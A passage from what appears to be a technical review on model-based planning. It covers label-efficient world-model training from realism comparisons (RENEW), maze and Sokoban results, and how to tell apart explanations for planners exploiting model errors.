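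$$\Pr(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_1 - \ell_2)}}$$

matches the annotators' choices. The question has to be about realism, because an annotator who judged success at the task might prefer a path through the wall that reaches the goal in 3 steps to a real path that takes 7.

This takes a lot of labels. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a million comparisons gave about the same prediction error as 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW reduces the number of labels needed by starting the imagined transitions from states where an ensemble disagrees, then repeating the process with the updated model. The next table shows the percentage of transitions in simulated mazes that the model predicted correctly, before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

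| Maze | Before | Comparisons from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons from random states made a trained model slightly worse, while the same number chosen by RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

All these labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, so the results don't show how well human annotators would do. The experiments also measured only accuracy and uncertainty, not whether planners chose better plans. In the 10 × 10 maze, 3% of the transitions were still wrong, and a single false gap in a wall is enough for a planner to find a false shortcut.

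RENEW relies on the same assumption as MOPO and MOReL, that exploitable errors lie where the model is uncertain, so it would probably miss an error that every member of the ensemble shares. Annotators who compare single transitions could catch an error like the ball passing through the cup in Lutter and colleagues' experiment. They would be much less likely to notice an arm that moves slightly too far at each step, although a long plan could depend on that error.

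### How much a working remedy proves

Training on the planner's own plans should help under any of the three explanations. If the chosen plan was overestimated by chance, carrying it out gives new evidence about its value. If the search followed a misleading direction, the new data include the real outcomes of plans in that direction. If the plan was far from the old data, the new data cover that region. New data can also correct a systematic error, provided the new measurements don't share it.

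For illustration, suppose an engineer considers the three explanations and a systematic error equally likely, at 25% each. If retraining on the planner's own plans has an 80% chance of working in every case, its success leaves all four at 25%. Now suppose averaging five models has an 80% chance of working against the optimizer's curse and a 20% chance against each of the others. By Bayes' rule, success would raise the probability of the optimizer's curse to 57%, and failure would lower it to 8%.

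Shorter horizons and early stopping are also poor tests, because they limit how much the planner can exploit any kind of error. Bayesian shrinkage is a more specific test, because it relies on knowing how noisy each estimate is.

Comparing two remedies for the same failure can be more informative than testing either alone. On Wall, adversarial world modeling barely changed the success rate of single CEM plans (30%, compared with 32% without it), while online world modeling raised it to 54%. Tian and colleagues had traced failures on this task to wrong positions in the recordings. Adversarial world modeling perturbs those recordings, so it keeps the wrong positions, while online world modeling adds new simulator trajectories, which can supply correct ones. These results are what we would expect if the recordings were at fault, but the new trajectories also covered new states, which could explain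 the improvement too. Tian and colleagues' repair is stronger evidence because it changed only the positions.
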